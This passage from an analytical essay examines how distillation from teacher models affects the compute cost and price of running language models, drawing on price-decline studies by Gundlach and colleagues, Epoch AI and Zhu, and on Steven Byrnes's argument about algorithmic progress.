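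Nobody knows a new model's lifetime token count in advance. Its developer may replace it within months, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where nobody counts the tokens. An analyst would have to estimate the total or give a range.

The compute required for a capability also depends on how many tokens a model needs for a task. Of the two Alibaba models compared earlier, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes about 22 times less compute per token than Qwen2.5-72B. But it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, so it used only about three times less compute to write its answers.

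### A provider's costs and its prices

Most published curves for running models track prices, which can differ greatly from costs. Running the 8-billion-parameter student would cost about 2.3 cents per million tokens at the training speed Meta reported for Llama 4 and DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour per processor. Epoch AI lists a July 2024 price of 10 cents for Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size. Part of the gap is probably because processors are less efficient at generating text than at training, and part may be profit.

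Under the same assumptions, the average charge is about $1.2 million. Recovering it would add 1.2 cents per million tokens if the student served 10¹⁴ tokens, and about a hundredth of a cent if it served 10¹⁶.

Whether customers pay that amount depends on who sells the model. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight student pays for hardware but usually not for training the student or its teacher. Competition between hosts should push the price towards the running cost, leaving effectively no charge for the teacher's training. A company that sells its own student through an API may try to recover some of that training cost. It could also sell at a loss to win customers, and outsiders can't tell how much of the price covers each cost.

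What a follower pays for teaching also depends on whether it buys text from an API or runs an open-weight teacher itself. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives a price of $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI flagship. At that price, the 4.3 billion tokens in the dataset for DeepSeek-R1's students would cost about $129,000. DeepSeek used 5,000 processor-hours to create that dataset, or $10,000 at its assumed rental price. The models differ, so the gap doesn't measure OpenAI's profit. But a follower who buys text from an API may be contributing to the teacher's training cost, while one who runs an open-weight teacher pays only for the hardware.

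### The price of a benchmark score

Gundlach and colleagues measured how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They took the token price from each model's cheapest provider, as listed on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on a test. This includes the extra cost of reasoning models that write long answers. The three tests were GPQA Diamond, a mock AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems.

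They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · log(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ · time

The second term accounts for differences in score, so β₂ measures how price changes over time for models with the same score. The main analysis leaves out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, because a buyer looking for the cheapest way to reach a score would ignore it.

The table gives the yearly reduction factors, with 90% intervals in brackets.

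| Models | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| Open-weight models, without hardware gains | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |

The paper's headline range of 5 to 10 times a year comes from these results. On SWE-bench Verified, the price fell 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data don't rule out a rise in price.

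Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate technical progress from competition. Anyone can host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Dividing the open-weight rates by the 1.4-fold yearly gain from hardware leaves about a 3-fold yearly gain, which they attribute to better algorithms.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four measures of efficiency progress and gives half the weight to the 3.2-fold rate from GPQA Diamond. That rate covers only open-weight models that improved on earlier scores or prices. Across all open-weight models, the adjusted factor falls to 0.85, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7, which is consistent with no progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the excluded models had other goals, such as speed. Selecting models that improved on scores or prices may also favor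 distilled students, which developers often make to be cheap to run.

The threefold rate does not isolate the effect of distillation, because Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress in a footnote to include distillation, better training data and sparse architectures. They also found that prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest, and they mention greater use of distillation as one possible reason.

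### Whether distillation keeps costs falling

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes attributed most of the threefold fall to distillation without measuring its effect. He describes himself as far from an expert on the subject.

One reader objected that distillation gives small models only a one-time boost. The reader's example was Google's Gemini family, where the gap between the small Flash model and the large Pro model was presumably about the same in version 3 as in version 2.5.

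Byrnes answered with an example at a fixed level of ability. Suppose one developer distills Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distills the stronger Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The better teacher might make up for the smaller size, so that both students get the same benchmark scores but the second takes 2.5 times less compute to run. The reader accepted that distilling into a model of fixed size could keep bringing gains, but attributed them largely to better data.

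Much of the disagreement depends on why the teachers improve. If a new teacher is better because of a better architecture or better data, the same changes might improve small models without a teacher. Distillation would then give small models a roughly constant advantage, as the reader argued. If the new teacher is better because it is larger and took more compute to train, small models could not make the same change without becoming large themselves. Distillation would pass on some of the benefit of that extra compute, and running costs would keep falling as long as somebody kept paying for better teachers.

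A zero charge hides the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose, with invented figures, that Opus 3.5 took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, Opus 4.5 took ten times as much, and each had six students. With a zero charge, and leaving out the students' own training, compute per token falls 2.5-fold between Byrnes's two students. If each student is instead charged a sixth of its teacher's training compute, spread over 10¹⁴ tokens, the fall is only 1.3-fold. Over 10¹⁶ tokens, the charge adds little to each token, and the fall is again almost 2.5-fold.

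Gundlach and colleagues' data cover only 19 months, which is too short to settle the argument. If developers adopted distillation during that time and it cut running costs fivefold, that one-time drop would average out to a 2.8-fold fall per year. That is almost all of the measured rate, even though the drop would not be repeated.

The models that set the lowest prices offer some support for Byrnes. In Epoch AI's price table, the cheapest way to match GPT-4 Turbo on GPQA Diamond fell 125-fold, from $15 per million tokens in November 2023 to 12 cents in December 2024. The last step, from $2.19 to 12 cents, made up 60% of that fall on a logarithmic scale. It came with Microsoft's phi-4, which was trained partly on text written by GPT-4o. But phi-4 cut the price of matching the original GPT-4, which scored lower, by only a cent. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash had already brought that price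 down from $6 to 13 cents.

The experiments on small models are evidence against a simple version of Byrnes's claim. Because of the capacity gap, a better teacher does not always make a better student of the same size. Apple's experiments also suggest that, for predicting web text, a small model trained without a teacher can match a distilled one if it gets roughly twice as much training. For the 8-billion-parameter student, doubling the training would add compute equal to 3% of what the model uses to run over 10¹⁵ tokens. A developer who expected that much use could skip the teacher and spend only slightly more compute on training and running the student.

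For such abilities, distillation makes a small model cheaper to create, but the model is cheap to run because it is small. The case for distillation is stronger in competition mathematics, where DeepSeek's small model did much worse when trained with reinforcement learning than when distilled from a teacher. Even there, nobody has shown how much of the fall in running costs would disappear without teachers.

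### When teachers get more expensive

If each generation of students needs a more expensive teacher, adding an average or full charge to the running cost makes the total fall more slowly and can eventually make it rise. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Suppose teachers follow that trend while running costs fall 4.6-fold a year, the rate for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond with hardware gains included. The table sets the first year's running cost at 1 and its teacher charge at 0.05 per token, and leaves out the cost of training the students themselves.

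| Year | Zero charge | Charge, with constant use | Charge, with use growing 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.15 | 0.06 |

If use stays constant, the total starts to rise after the first year. If use grows as fast as the cost of teachers, the charge per token stays at 0.05 and the total keeps falling, but only 1.6-fold in the third year. Use would have to grow 16-fold a year (3.5 × 4.6) to keep the charge at the same proportion of running costs and let the total fall 4.6-fold each year.

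This example probably overstates the problem. Matching a fixed score may not require the newest teacher, since a developer can distill an older model again with better methods. A teacher may also have more students as the market grows, which reduces the share of its training compute charged to each one. The flattening is most likely where lower running costs depend on the newest and largest teachers.

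If the developer of an open-weight teacher stopped training new teachers because it couldn't recover the cost, hosts would still offer the existing students at low prices, so those prices would not directly show the change. The first sign would be that no smaller students reached the same score. An API company could raise the price of its students to help pay for the next teacher, or accept lower profits and keep cutting their prices for a while.

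### Prices in 2026

By one measure, the price of a fixed score has continued to fall, by a factor of 13 a year. Epoch AI reported this figure in September 2026 in *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the analysis follows the cheapest model for each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and accounts for the number of tokens used. At a high score on GPQA Diamond, the cost per question fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents with one of OpenAI's o3 models to 0.04 cents with its GPT-5.6 Luna.

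The fall in price slows with time, from an average of 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reaches a score to 32% a quarter (about 4.7-fold a year) two years later. This may be because the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up, though Emberson and Roodman did not test this explanation. If so, much of the early fall is in profit rather than running costs. The later rate is close to the 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold falls that Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models, where profits should already be small.

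Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall by looking at the whole market instead of just the cheapest models. Zhu estimated how list prices vary with capability, then measured how the price of a given capability changed each month. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or a factor of 1.7.

Nearly all of the largest monthly price falls came from new models, while prices for existing models barely changed. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini together accounted for 64% of the fall in September 2025, and GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini accounted for almost all of the fall in May. DeepSeek-R1, which is not a small model, contributed the most in February. Zhu's data don't identify which models had teachers, but mini and nano models are the kind Byrnes meant.

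Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. We would expect this if the one-time explanation were right and most developers had already adopted distillation, but it is weak evidence for that explanation. The interval includes a fall of 17%, and prices could also have stopped falling because companies were keeping more of their savings as profit. Zhu also could not establish a fall in the price per completed task. The data on token use covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, too few to test their 13-fold estimate.

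Eleven weeks after releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI priced GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of GPT-5.5's price per token. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that Luna did better than GPT-5.5 on 9 of 23 benchmarks and worse on 14, including a test of recall from long texts, where Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. Luna is a cheaper substitute only for some tasks, and we can't tell from its lower price alone whether a teacher made it possible.

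Competition makes recent prices even harder to interpret. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. A better test of Byrnes's claim would track the compute that open-weight models need to complete the same tasks, with separate curves for models trained with and without teachers.
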